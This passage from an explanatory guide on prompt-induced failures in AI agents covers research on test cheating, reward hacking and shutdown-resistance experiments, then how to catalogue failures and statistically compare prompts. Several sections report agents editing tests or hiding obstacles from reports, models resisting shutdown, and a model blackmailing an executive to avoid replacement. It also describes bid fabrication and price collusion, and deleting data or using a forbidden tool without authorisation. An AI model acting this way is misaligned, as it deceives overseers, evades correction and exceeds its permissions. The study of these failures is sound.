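The effect was much smaller on repairs to real software that span several files. Replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. These agents also had more tools than those in the first set, so difficulty may not be the only reason the wording helped less. A single odd test is easier to mistake for a genuine requirement than two that contradict each other, and even with the strict prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks in which one test required a wrong value.

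Giving the agents an acceptable way to fail worked better. Zhong and colleagues told them to submit a short phrase asking for human help if they found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the run. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1 improved much less. Ending the run also prevents further attempts, but this probably explains little of the drop, because allowing several attempts instead of one had raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%.

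OpenAI reported a similar result with newer models in November 2026. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions, but developers who build other agents on the same models have to write their own. Even an agent that reports an obstacle may not respect it, since it could work around a limit and then describe exactly what it did.

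For Larkfield's overnight agent, the equivalent line would be, "If a refund needs approval, leave it in the queue and list it in the morning report." The agent could then leave the armchair refund in the queue and still have done its job.

### Profit as the only goal

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, gives agents a goal with few stated limits. In its simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the simulation adds suppliers who act against the model's interests, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs.

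Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an article on a fan site, quotes the instruction to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", measured "after one year of operation". Most people would read "whatever it takes" as a call for effort and assume that fraud is still forbidden. A model has to infer that limit because the prompt doesn't state it, and there is no scoring penalty for failing to do so.

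Anthropic and Andon Labs used milder wording when they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the task was to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". This wording specifies how the model should earn the money, whereas the simulation's instruction rules out no method.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59 in the simulation in February 2026, beating Gemini 3's previous record of $5,478.16. In August, Andon Labs published results from a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance,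 $11,182. It fabricated supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

The reported results compare models rather than instructions, so they are better evidence about the models than about the effect of the phrase "whatever it takes". To test the wording, Andon Labs could run the same simulation with "without deceiving anyone" added to the instructions and count the deceptions.

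The phrase can't be the whole cause, because Claude Opus 4.7 behaved dishonestly in Vending-Bench 2, whereas Andon Labs found no clear instances of such conduct by Opus 4.8. Anthropic traced part of the problem to training meant to teach Opus 4.7 business skills and how to resist hostile agents, and removed that training for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 earned less because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals, so an operator choosing between the two by final balance would have picked Opus 4.7.

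### The shutdown experiments

The most detailed argument over whether such tests reveal a model's disposition or a badly written prompt is about experiments Palisade Research published in 2025. Each model had a series of math problems to solve and was told partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down its machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown, which many readers took as a sign of a drive for self-preservation.

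Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, replied in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed what the user's first message contained about shutdown, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| First message | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
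| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the model look worse than it was, because the team counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of their runs with each of the last two messages. All three models also complied every time, even under the original instructions, when the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers.

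A smaller independent check, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, produced a similar result. A participant in a one-week research sprint ran o4-mini in Palisade's environment, 100 times with each of two wordings. With a system prompt that told it to "allow yourself to be shut down, even if you have not completed the task", the model resisted about 15% of the time, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had measured. With clarified wording based on DeepMind's, it never resisted.

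A count of zero doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If a model resists with probability $f$, the chance of seeing no resistance in $N$ runs is $(1-f)^N$, which falls below 5% once

$$f > \frac{3}{N}$$

approximately. BlueDot's 100 runs can therefore rule out a rate above about 3%, and DeepMind's 1,000 runs a rate above about 0.3%. For an agent that faces such a conflict thousands of times, 0.3% could still matter.

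The DeepMind team concludes that the models were working to complete their assigned task and that it was unclear to them which instruction took priority. Gemini's reasoning supports this, as it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance notice and in 89% of the smaller number with it. The team sees the danger as accidents caused by unclear instructions, and considers the test too noisy to detect a mild preference for survival.

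Critics in the discussion below the article objected that the instructions had not been very ambiguous. One compared the test to a quiz in which the teacher has told students to let go of their pens if somebody takes them, so a student wouldn't hide the pen. A member of the DeepMind side instead compared it to an escape room, where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and a player may well treat the announcement as another puzzle.

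BlueDot's baseline wording supports the critics here, because "even if you have not completed the task" already resolves the conflict that supposedly confused the model. The clarified wording emphasized the priority more but added little that a careful reader would have missed. DeepMind's version also told Gemini to keep asking for problems after the shutdown message, because the model sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to comply. The jump from 84% to 100% therefore reflects both a clearer priority and a clearer procedure.

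Another objection is that the reasoning that leads a model to resist shutdown applies to almost any goal. A model can resist because it couldn't otherwise finish its mathematics, without valuing its own survival. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favor the same means, such as staying switched on. On this view, an instruction about shutdown stops that resistance but leaves the same reasoning in place for situations the prompt doesn't mention. One critic guessed that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have removed the resistance. A defender of DeepMind's account agreed, arguing that the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

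Defenders argue that a goal a model adopts from its prompt is far less dangerous than one it carries from task to task. If operators can write "allowing shutdown always takes precedence" and the model obeys, they have a practical means of control. This is a good argument as long as operators know which instructions to write. Palisade tried clarifying its prompts, but some resistance remained. DeepMind's instruction removed the resistance, and its tests confirmed that Palisade's prompts worked less well.

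### When unclear wording is the normal wording

A failure that disappears with better wording still happens to people who use the worse wording. Let $s$ be the share of agents running with the unclear version, $r_u$ the failure rate with it and $r_c$ the rate with the clear one. The overall rate is

$$r = s\,r_u + (1-s)\,r_c$$

On the short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated at a rate of 92% with the loose prompt and 1% with the other. If a tenth of developers wrote the loose prompt, the overall rate on impossible tasks would be about 10%, and more than nine-tenths of the cheating would come from that tenth. Neither ImpossibleBench nor DeepMind's reply estimates $s$. It may well be high, because prompt B is an ordinary request to write a function, and most people who tell an agent to comply with a shutdown would think they had been clear.

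Comparing rates across wordings shows how far a developer can fix the problem by changing the prompt. Finding out whether a model is disposed to the behavior requires other comparisons. One is whether the behavior persists when the wording is clear, as GPT-5's cheating on the repair tasks did. The other is whether models behave differently when given the same prompt, as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did in the vending simulation.

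Training can produce such differences by accident. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 commentary on those models' system card, reports that Anthropic found about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded some form of cheating or left an opening for it. Some rewarded guessing credentials, and this behavior spread to other settings. A model trained this way may need a prohibition that another model would not. The commentary also notes that Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the things its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 doesn't cover.

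Both kinds of comparison become harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, as Gemini did. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changes behavior. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would make the prompt look safer than it is, while a model that treats a shutdown notice as a puzzle could look more dangerous than it is.

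### What explicit prohibitions achieve

Explicitly forbidding an unwanted action can make it less common without preventing it entirely. Anthropic tested this in its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which models handled email for a simulated company and learned that a newer system would replace them. Many models tried to prevent this by blackmailing an executive. Direct instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage made blackmail much rarer but did not come close to eliminating it.

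Conflicting instructions alone don't easily explain the same study's results. Most of the models still used blackmail when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected several causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario. A clearer goal can't remove a conflict that comes from the model itself, which may be why the prohibitions fell short.

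A rule against one method also fails when an agent finds another way to get the same result. Every ImpossibleBench prompt for the short problems forbade changing the tests, and agents had the same prohibition on the software repairs with contradictory tests. On those repairs, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests anyway in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 more often left the tests alone and cheated in other ways, such as writing code that detected the tests and returned the results needed to pass.

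In other cases, the model interprets a rule in a way that permits the action it goes on to take. During Anthropic's audit of Opus 5, a system message reminded the model that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The user had asked it to "clean up the batch" one turn earlier. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, treated the earlier request as sufficient authorization and deleted 120 jobs, even though the words "in the current turn" exclude that reading. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught a near-final version of Opus 5 fetching a web page with a tool that its system prompt had prohibited. It had reasoned that the rule applied only in some circumstances, and it didn't tell the user.

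Such cases are rare. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It reports the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1, which sometimes overstated what the user had authorized. That is still up to 100 cases per million completions, and a long task can take many completions.

Restricting access prevents cheating more reliably than prompt wording does. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the repairs fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' performance and stopped them from editing the tests, which especially helped with Opus 4.1, but they could still cheat in other ways.

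An approval check in the refund tool for amounts above $200 would stop Larkfield's agent from refunding the armchair in one payment, but an agent told to empty the queue could still issue three refunds of $150. To prevent that, the shop would have to remove the sentence about the queue being empty by morning from the agent's instructions and make the tool check the total refunded on each order.

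## How to catalogue prompt-induced failures

Larkfield's developers now know that their return policy is ambiguous, that their harness can cut off the approval rule and that an agent might split one large refund into three. If they don't write this down, a colleague who tidies the prompt next year may delete the words "of delivery" as needless detail. Tian and colleagues include this problem in their taxonomy of prompt defects, describing how a new developer removes an odd phrase without knowing why it is there and the old failure returns. A catalogue reduces this risk by recording each failure with its fix and the evidence for its cause.

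### What existing schemes classify

Tian and colleagues sort flaws in prompts and in how teams manage those prompts. They gathered recurring problems from research papers and from guides by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then refined the categories in workshops. Each of the six categories has several subtypes, and the table shows one from each.

| Category | One subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
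| Specification and intent | Ambiguous instruction | "Make it better," with no criteria |
| Input and content | Incorrect information | A false claim that a function always returns a positive integer |
| Structure and formatting | Syntax error | A code block that opens and never closes |
| Context and memory | Missing context | A follow-up question without the answer it refers to |
| Performance and efficiency | Too many examples | Ten solved examples for a task that needs none |
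| Maintainability and engineering | Hard-coded prompts | A correction that reaches one copy of a prompt and misses another |

Tian and colleagues wanted categories that don't overlap, but some do. Their example of an excessively long prompt, twenty complete code files, fails because of truncation, which is also a subtype in the context and memory category. Other subtypes aren't flaws in the prompt's text. "Insufficient prompt testing" describes how a team works, and "integration mismatch" covers cases in which the prompt requests the right format but the model doesn't produce it.

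Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, starts from the whole application and draws fifteen failures from published research:

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts; self-contradiction; plans that stall or loop; overconfidence; ignored task constraints |
| Input and context | Ambiguous or incomplete prompts; prompt injection; lost context; unfamiliar subject matter; conflicting instructions |
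| System and operation | Wrong tool calls; failures of outside tools; breakdowns between agents; broken business rules; quality lost to cost-cutting |

According to Vinay, engineers often blame a model's reasoning for confusion that was already in its input. The grouping doesn't entirely prevent that mistake. It classes ignoring a task constraint as a reasoning failure, but Vinay writes that conflicts between instructions and context often trigger this failure, and the grouping lists conflicting instructions separately as an input failure.

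In *PROMPTPRISM*, Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify the parts of a prompt, whether or not they are faulty. The structural level records the role of each message, such as system or user. The semantic level records the purpose of each passage, such as instruction, reference information or output constraint. The syntactic level records positions, separators and marks such as list numbers. They derived these categories from linguistic theory and acknowledge that they may have missed patterns that a study of real prompts would reveal.

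This scheme gives a precise way to record where something went wrong, but not what went wrong. Position can matter a great deal. On one text-generation task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 56 to 13 when Jeoung and colleagues moved the question to the middle of the prompt. Changing the separators made no statistically significant difference.

For security, OWASP (2026), a nonprofit foundation, publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order in the August 2026 edition:

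1. Prompt injection
2. Disclosure of sensitive information
3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption of computing resources
7. Misinformation
8. Exposure of hidden context, such as the system prompt
9. Weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings that retrieval systems search
10. Improper handling of outputs

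Practitioners' votes determined three-quarters of OWASP's ranking of LLM risks, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The rest came from 6,639 recorded incidents sorted by automated classifiers. Prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but one could use the same argument to explain away any gap between experts' fears and recorded incidents.

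*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a separate list for agents. Its risks, which hundreds of contributors and an expert board helped to select, include hijacked goals, poisoned memory and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. It gives a real incident or demonstrated exploit for six of the ten.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises a list from April 2025 that rested mainly on interviews and on threat modeling, which means working out in advance how an attacker might proceed. For the new version, the company's red team spent a year attacking deployed agents. The results contradicted some of the original predictions and led to seven additions:

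- Compromised plugins, tools or prompt templates from outside suppliers
- Goal hijacking
- False claims of identity or permission between agents
- Instructions hidden in images or on screens
- Misleading information planted early in a session to bias later steps
- Abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- Disclosure of the agent's internal design

Nobody attacked Larkfield when its assistant refused the lamp refund, so most of these security categories don't apply. The closest is OWASP's misinformation category, and OWASP lists ambiguous prompts as one cause of misinformation.

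### Whether raters agree

If two people label the same failure differently, counts of each label mean little. Raw agreement can mislead, because people who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two Larkfield reviewers each label 80% of failures "ambiguous instruction" and the rest "missing context". They would agree on 68% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.53.

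Neither Tian and colleagues nor Vinay reports a test of agreement, and the accounts of how OWASP and Microsoft built their lists don't mention one. Evidence from related schemes is better. MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, lists 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) gives MAST's figure for labels assigned by a language model. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students label bugs that developers had reported in agent software. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) sorted 51 defects in the prompt files of one working system.

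| Scheme | What the raters labeled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Runs by teams of agents | Kappa 0.88 between people, 0.77 between a language model and experts |
| Islam and colleagues | Type, root cause, effect and component of each bug | "Slight" at first, kappa 0.93 to 1.00 at the end |
| Calboreanu | Category and severity of prompt defects | Kappa 0.80 for category, 0.46 for severity |
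| Jeoung and colleagues | Quality of a model's labels for parts of prompts | Correlations of 0.55 to 1.00 |

The two students compared labels at eleven points and discussed their disagreements each time. Their final scores therefore show that people can learn to apply the scheme in the same way, but not that a newcomer would. Calboreanu's check covered only 18 defects and used no independent human raters. The verifiers in the study by Jeoung and colleagues judged labels that a model had proposed, which is easier than choosing labels from scratch.

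The low figure for severity is a reason to describe consequences factually. Reviewers may disagree about whether a wrong refusal is "medium" or "high" severity, but they can agree that a customer didn't get the $60 she was owed.

Language models can do some of the labeling. Islam and colleagues' automated labeler cost about one cent per post. But in *MAESTRO* (2026), model judges sometimes gave different detailed causes for the same failure, even with identical inputs and definitions, so a person should check a sample. Larkfield could test its own labels by having two people classify the same 30 failures independently, then rewriting the definitions they disagree on most.

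### Separating cause, failure and consequence

Suppose a hidden instruction in a repair report makes Larkfield's assistant email one customer's address to another customer. Three OWASP entries apply to this failure. Prompt injection is the cause, sensitive information disclosure is the consequence, and excessive agency is the reason the assistant could send the email. If the catalogue had only one "type" field, the reviewer would have to record one of these and lose the other two.

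A catalogue should also record the cause of an accidental failure separately from its effect. The phrase "within 30 days" in a prompt can lead the assistant to wrongly refuse one customer, quote another a deadline that is too early, and treat two identical requests differently. A wrong refusal can also come from a missing delivery date or bad arithmetic.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied 255 bugs in which the harness mishandled something the model did. The bugs came from four agent projects, including OpenAI's Codex. They labeled the model's behavior and the visible symptom separately, and found that the two matched only loosely. The most common behavior led to 54 silent errors (the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong), 8 retry loops, 2 crashes, 2 error messages and a hang. Silent errors came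 from seven of the eight behaviors.

The ambiguous return policy shows how two schemes can classify one case differently. In Tian and colleagues' scheme, it is an ambiguous instruction, a defect in specification and intent, and the remedy is to rewrite the sentence. MAST's closest label is "fail to ask for clarification", which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) explains as an agent proceeding despite ambiguity. That label describes the agent's conduct during a run and suggests a different remedy, teaching the assistant to ask. That remedy would fail here because the customer doesn't know which date the shop counts from.

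Under Vinay's scheme, this could be an input failure, because the prompt is ambiguous, or a system failure, because the refusal breaks the shop's rule. With separate fields, the cataloguer doesn't have to choose one label. "Ambiguous instruction" goes under cause, "refused without asking" under observed behavior, and the missing $60 under consequence.

A team that wants to compare its records with outside lists can keep a table of equivalents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) does this with MAST, marking which categories are the same, which become more acute, which change meaning and which have no counterpart.

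### What an entry contains

This is the completed entry for the lamp case. The model and the shop are both invented, and the counts come from the earlier comparison of the two policy sentences.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | 14, fixed |
| Prompt version | System prompt 7, return policy 3, refund tool 2, with the exact text sent to the model in each run |
| Place in the prompt | Return policy, first sentence |
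| Model and settings | Model A, version of 1 March; medium effort; default temperature; limit of 1,000 output tokens |
| Triggering inputs | 100 saved messages with their order records, including the lamp: ordered 35 days ago, delivered 24 days ago |
| Expected behavior | Count from delivery and issue the refund |
| Observed behavior | Counts from the order date and refuses, without asking or stating the assumption |
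| Cause | Ambiguous instruction: the policy gives no starting point for the 30 days |
| Failure rate | 310 wrong refusals in 1,000 runs (100 messages, 10 runs each) |
| Comparison prompt | Identical except for "within 30 days of delivery": 20 wrong refusals in 1,000 runs |
| Consequence | A customer did not receive $60 she was owed; staff can still pay it |
| Detection method | Her complaint on 5 April, then a script that checks each decision against the delivery date |
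| Fix | Return policy 4, with the words "of delivery", live on 8 April |
| Retest date | 8 July, or before any change to the model, settings, prompt or harness |

The version numbers aren't enough, because they don't cover the order records and earlier messages that the harness adds. Vinay warns that nobody can reliably reproduce a result weeks later without versioned prompts, snapshots of the context and records of tool calls.

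The entry gives both the number of messages and the number of runs because repeated runs of the same message can add little evidence. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the 31% failure rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If each message failed either every time or never, the repeats would add nothing, and the margin would be about 9 points.

In this case, the comparison prompt was also the fix, but the two can differ. For example, a tester might delete an entire paragraph to find out whether it matters, then fix only one sentence in it. The 20 refusals that remain after the fix need their own entry, with "unknown" as the cause, because marking the original entry "fixed" would otherwise hide them.

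### Where entries come from

Tests are the easiest source because the tester already knows the expected behavior and can count failures, but they only cover situations that somebody thought of.

Cataloguers can find other problems by reading the prompt. In Calboreanu's study, Claude agents audited 7,152 lines of instructions for a pipeline of seven agents. Over nine rounds, they found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. The count rose in some rounds, probably because corrections created new inconsistencies and later audits searched more widely. Of the 51 defects, 14 involved more than one file, so an auditor who read each file in isolation could have missed them. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends two. None of these defects has a measured failure rate, so a catalogue should leave that field blank until somebody measures it.

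Logs record what happens in actual use. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an idea of how many to read. In a collection of 3,211 failed runs, a random sample of 50 contained all the broad categories of failure and 81% of the 26 detailed ones. Finding 99% of the detailed categories took about 2,000 runs. Larkfield's assistant works alone and may fail in fewer ways, but 50 failed conversations would be a reasonable start.

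Finding the failed conversations is harder. In one Codex bug that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent said it had opened a browser's developer tools and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. The final answer looked fine, so only comparing it with the tool log could expose the error.

Complaints are already marked as failures, but they are a skewed sample. A customer who is wrongly denied a refund may complain, while one who wrongly receives a refund probably won't. Users can also misdiagnose the cause. Chen and colleagues found that users often wanted new safeguards in the harness where developers blamed the model. Until a comparison settles such a dispute, the cataloguer should enter "suspected" in the cause field.

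A published report of a failure can suggest what to test. If Larkfield's prompt had a line about matching the customer's tone, like the one xAI blamed in the Grok incident, the shop could test the prompt on abusive messages with and without the line. It would add an entry to its catalogue only if removing the line changed the results.

### Merging duplicates

Two reports belong in the same entry if they have the same cause, even when the symptoms differ. A quick check is to try the fix for one on the inputs of the other. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant gave 31 March as the last day to return a rug, when the right date was 11 April. If adding "of delivery" to the prompt corrects the date, her complaint belongs in entry 14 as a second observed failure. Another customer can't return a chair because the assistant mistook it for a sale item. That failure looks more like the lamp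 case, but adding "of delivery" won't fix it, so it needs a separate entry.

If a failure persists after part of the prompt is corrected, that part may still have been one of its causes. If the prompt also contained an old policy with the words "30 days from the order date", either text might be enough to produce the refusal, and correcting only one would appear to do nothing. The tester would have to compare four versions: the original, one with each correction, and one with both.

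The merged entry should keep every original report, with its date and inputs. The number of reports helps estimate how many customers a failure affects, and a reviewer who merged two cases by mistake can use the reports to separate them.

### When an entry expires

A failure rate applies only to the model, settings, prompt and harness it was measured with. If Larkfield switches to Model B, the 31% and 2% rates no longer apply, and the entry's status should change to "not tested on the current model". The entry should still be kept, because it contains 100 useful test messages and the ambiguous sentence would still be worth avoiding.

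The fix goes out of date along with the failure rate, because an instruction that helped one model can hurt its successor. Labels from outside sources can also go out of date. The 2026 OWASP list renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure" and changed what it covers, so an entry that uses such a label should give the edition.

Vinay describes version drift, in which a provider retunes a model and an unchanged workflow starts to behave differently. Because this can happen without notice, the entry has a date for the next retest as well as a list of changes that require one.

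A retest can be small if it only has to catch a large failure. If the 31% rate returned, twelve runs on twelve different messages would all pass only about 1% of the time. Detecting a small change takes far more runs. Larkfield would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 4% from one of 2%.

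## How to estimate the effect on a deployed application

Entry 14 in Larkfield's catalogue records a 2% failure rate with the corrected return policy. To judge how much that matters, the shop also needs to know how many customers ask about the deadline and how often anybody notices a wrong answer. It faces a similar question whenever it edits the prompt. Suppose the developers write system prompt 8, a shorter version of prompt 7, because newer models seem to need fewer instructions. They then have to decide whether to deploy it.

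### Choosing the test inputs

The 100 messages saved with entry 14 can show whether an old failure has returned. But they all concern the return deadline, and prompt 8 might cause problems in conversations about exchanges or broken goods. The developers also need a random sample of recent conversations, with their order records and tool results. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend testing representative conditions first, then looking for conditions where failures are more likely or more severe.

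Any overall score that combines the two sets should weight them by how often each kind of message occurs in real use. If half the test messages concern deadlines, and prompt 8 fails on 10% of those and 1% of the rest, the raw failure rate is 5.5%. If only 5% of real conversations concern deadlines, the failure rate in deployment would be about 1.5%.

Twenty rewordings of one complaint also provide much less information than complaints from twenty customers, because the model tends to succeed or fail on all the rewordings together. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the effect of similar questions on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, by comparing neighboring models in the top ten. If all questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps. Allowing for similarities between questions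 on the same subject raised that number to six.

### Running both prompts on the same inputs

Each test conversation should be run with both prompts, using the same model and settings. Only conversations where one prompt succeeds and the other fails help to decide which prompt is better. Suppose that in 1,300 conversations, only prompt 7 succeeds in 117 and only prompt 8 succeeds in 78. The outcomes differ in 195 conversations, or 15%, and prompt 8 succeeds in 39 fewer than prompt 7, so its success rate is 3 percentage points lower.

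Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which the prompts disagree and $\delta$ the drop the developers want to detect. The number of tasks they need is about

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size $\delta$ (the test's power). With $d = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.03$, the test needs about 1,300 tasks. If the prompts disagreed on only 5% of tasks, about 430 would be enough. Running each prompt on a separate set of conversations usually takes more. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one in the median case.

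Many tests are far smaller than this. With 200 tasks and the same 15% disagreement, a real 3-point drop would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports a comparison of two set-ups for answering questions about videos. Of 200 items, only the first set-up was right on 18, and only the second was right on 17. A comparison like that has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 8.3 points.

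The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) ran a paired test in which several models classified the same documents under three prompts. It could measure differences between prompts to within about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents, and to within 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001. Anthropic eventually traced a drop of about 3% to its length limits in Claude Code. A set of a few hundred tasks could easily have missed a drop of that size.

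A prompt change may cause a substantial drop in success rate even if the measured difference isn't significant. Suppose that, of the 1,300 tasks, 100 succeed only with prompt 7 and 95 only with prompt 8. The measured drop is 0.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a drop of 2.5. At 20,000 conversations a day, a drop of 2.5 points would mean 500 more failures daily. The developers should decide before the test how large a drop they could accept, then check whether the interval excludes anything larger. Halving the width of the interval would take about 5,200 tasks.

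### Repeated runs and unreliable graders

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how reliable a single run is for judging refusals. Single answers from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same request 92.5% of the time, and a majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. Larkfield's developers should record the share of runs that fail rather than the majority verdict, which can hide frequent failures however many runs it is based on. A message that fails in 31% of runs passes by majority, yet almost a third of the customers who send it get a wrong answer.

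Repeats can't replace new messages, though. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that allows for several runs per question. The idea is to split the variation in the difference between the prompts into a part $\omega^2$ that comes from the messages and a part $\sigma^2$ that comes from rerunning them. With $K$ runs per message,

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

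If $\omega^2$ is 0.05 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.10, running each message five times instead of once reduces the number of messages needed from about 1,300 to about 610, but increases the number of runs of each prompt from about 1,300 to about 3,050. Repeats are therefore more useful when suitable messages are scarce than when the shop has thousands in its logs.

Somebody or something then has to score all these answers. A script can compare a refund decision with the delivery date, but a judgment about whether a reply was misleading usually falls to a person or another model. Automated graders can miss a lot. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark on investment reasoning, checked its failure detector against 200 answers that people had labeled. For the most common failure, the detector caught 46% of the real cases, and 76.5% of its alarms were right. A correction for both errors is

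$$\text{true failures} \approx \text{flagged answers} \times \frac{\text{share of alarms that are right}}{\text{share of failures caught}}$$

The failure was present in 42.5% of the answers, but at these rates the detector would have flagged only about 25%.

Grader errors can distort a comparison between two prompts even when the same grader scores both. If a grader catches half the failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, a true 3-point drop in the success rate shows up as 1.35 points, which takes roughly five times as many tasks to detect. If the grader also gives short answers higher scores, one prompt could win just by making replies shorter.

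Human labels aren't always a firm standard either. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) used a GPT-5 judge to find invented content in summaries of radiology reports. The judge's agreement with each of two radiologists was only 0.52 (F1 score, where 1 is perfect), and the radiologists' agreement with each other was even lower, at 0.46. A better judge model wouldn't fix that, because the radiologists disagreed about what counted as invented.

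### Finding the line responsible

If prompt 8 does worse, the developers have to find out which deletion caused it. They can restore the deleted lines to prompt 8 one at a time, or delete them from prompt 7 one at a time. It is worth trying both, because the two methods can give different answers. Suppose two of the deleted lines both say that the 30 days run from delivery. Restoring either one to prompt 8 fixes the failure. Deleting either one from prompt 7 does no harm, because the other remains, so the deletion method, which OpenAI recommends for trimming prompts, would make both lines appear safe to delete. If instead the assistant needs two lines together, restoring only one to prompt 8 doesn't help, but deleting either one from prompt 7 reproduces the failure.

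Testing many lines produces false alarms. With ten harmless lines and a 5% threshold for each, the chance that at least one looks harmful is about 40% if the tests are independent. The RVL-CDIP audit addressed this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Larkfield could also retest the one or two lines that look worst on new conversations.

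Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has also told its developers to apply an instruction written for one model only to that model, which they had not done with the length limits.

### What a clean test leaves open

Some failures are too rare to compare in this way. Suppose Larkfield runs 300 independent conversations about refunds above $200, and the assistant never issues one without approval. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 clean runs as the exact minimum for ruling out a 1% rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives about 2,995 for ruling out 0.1%.

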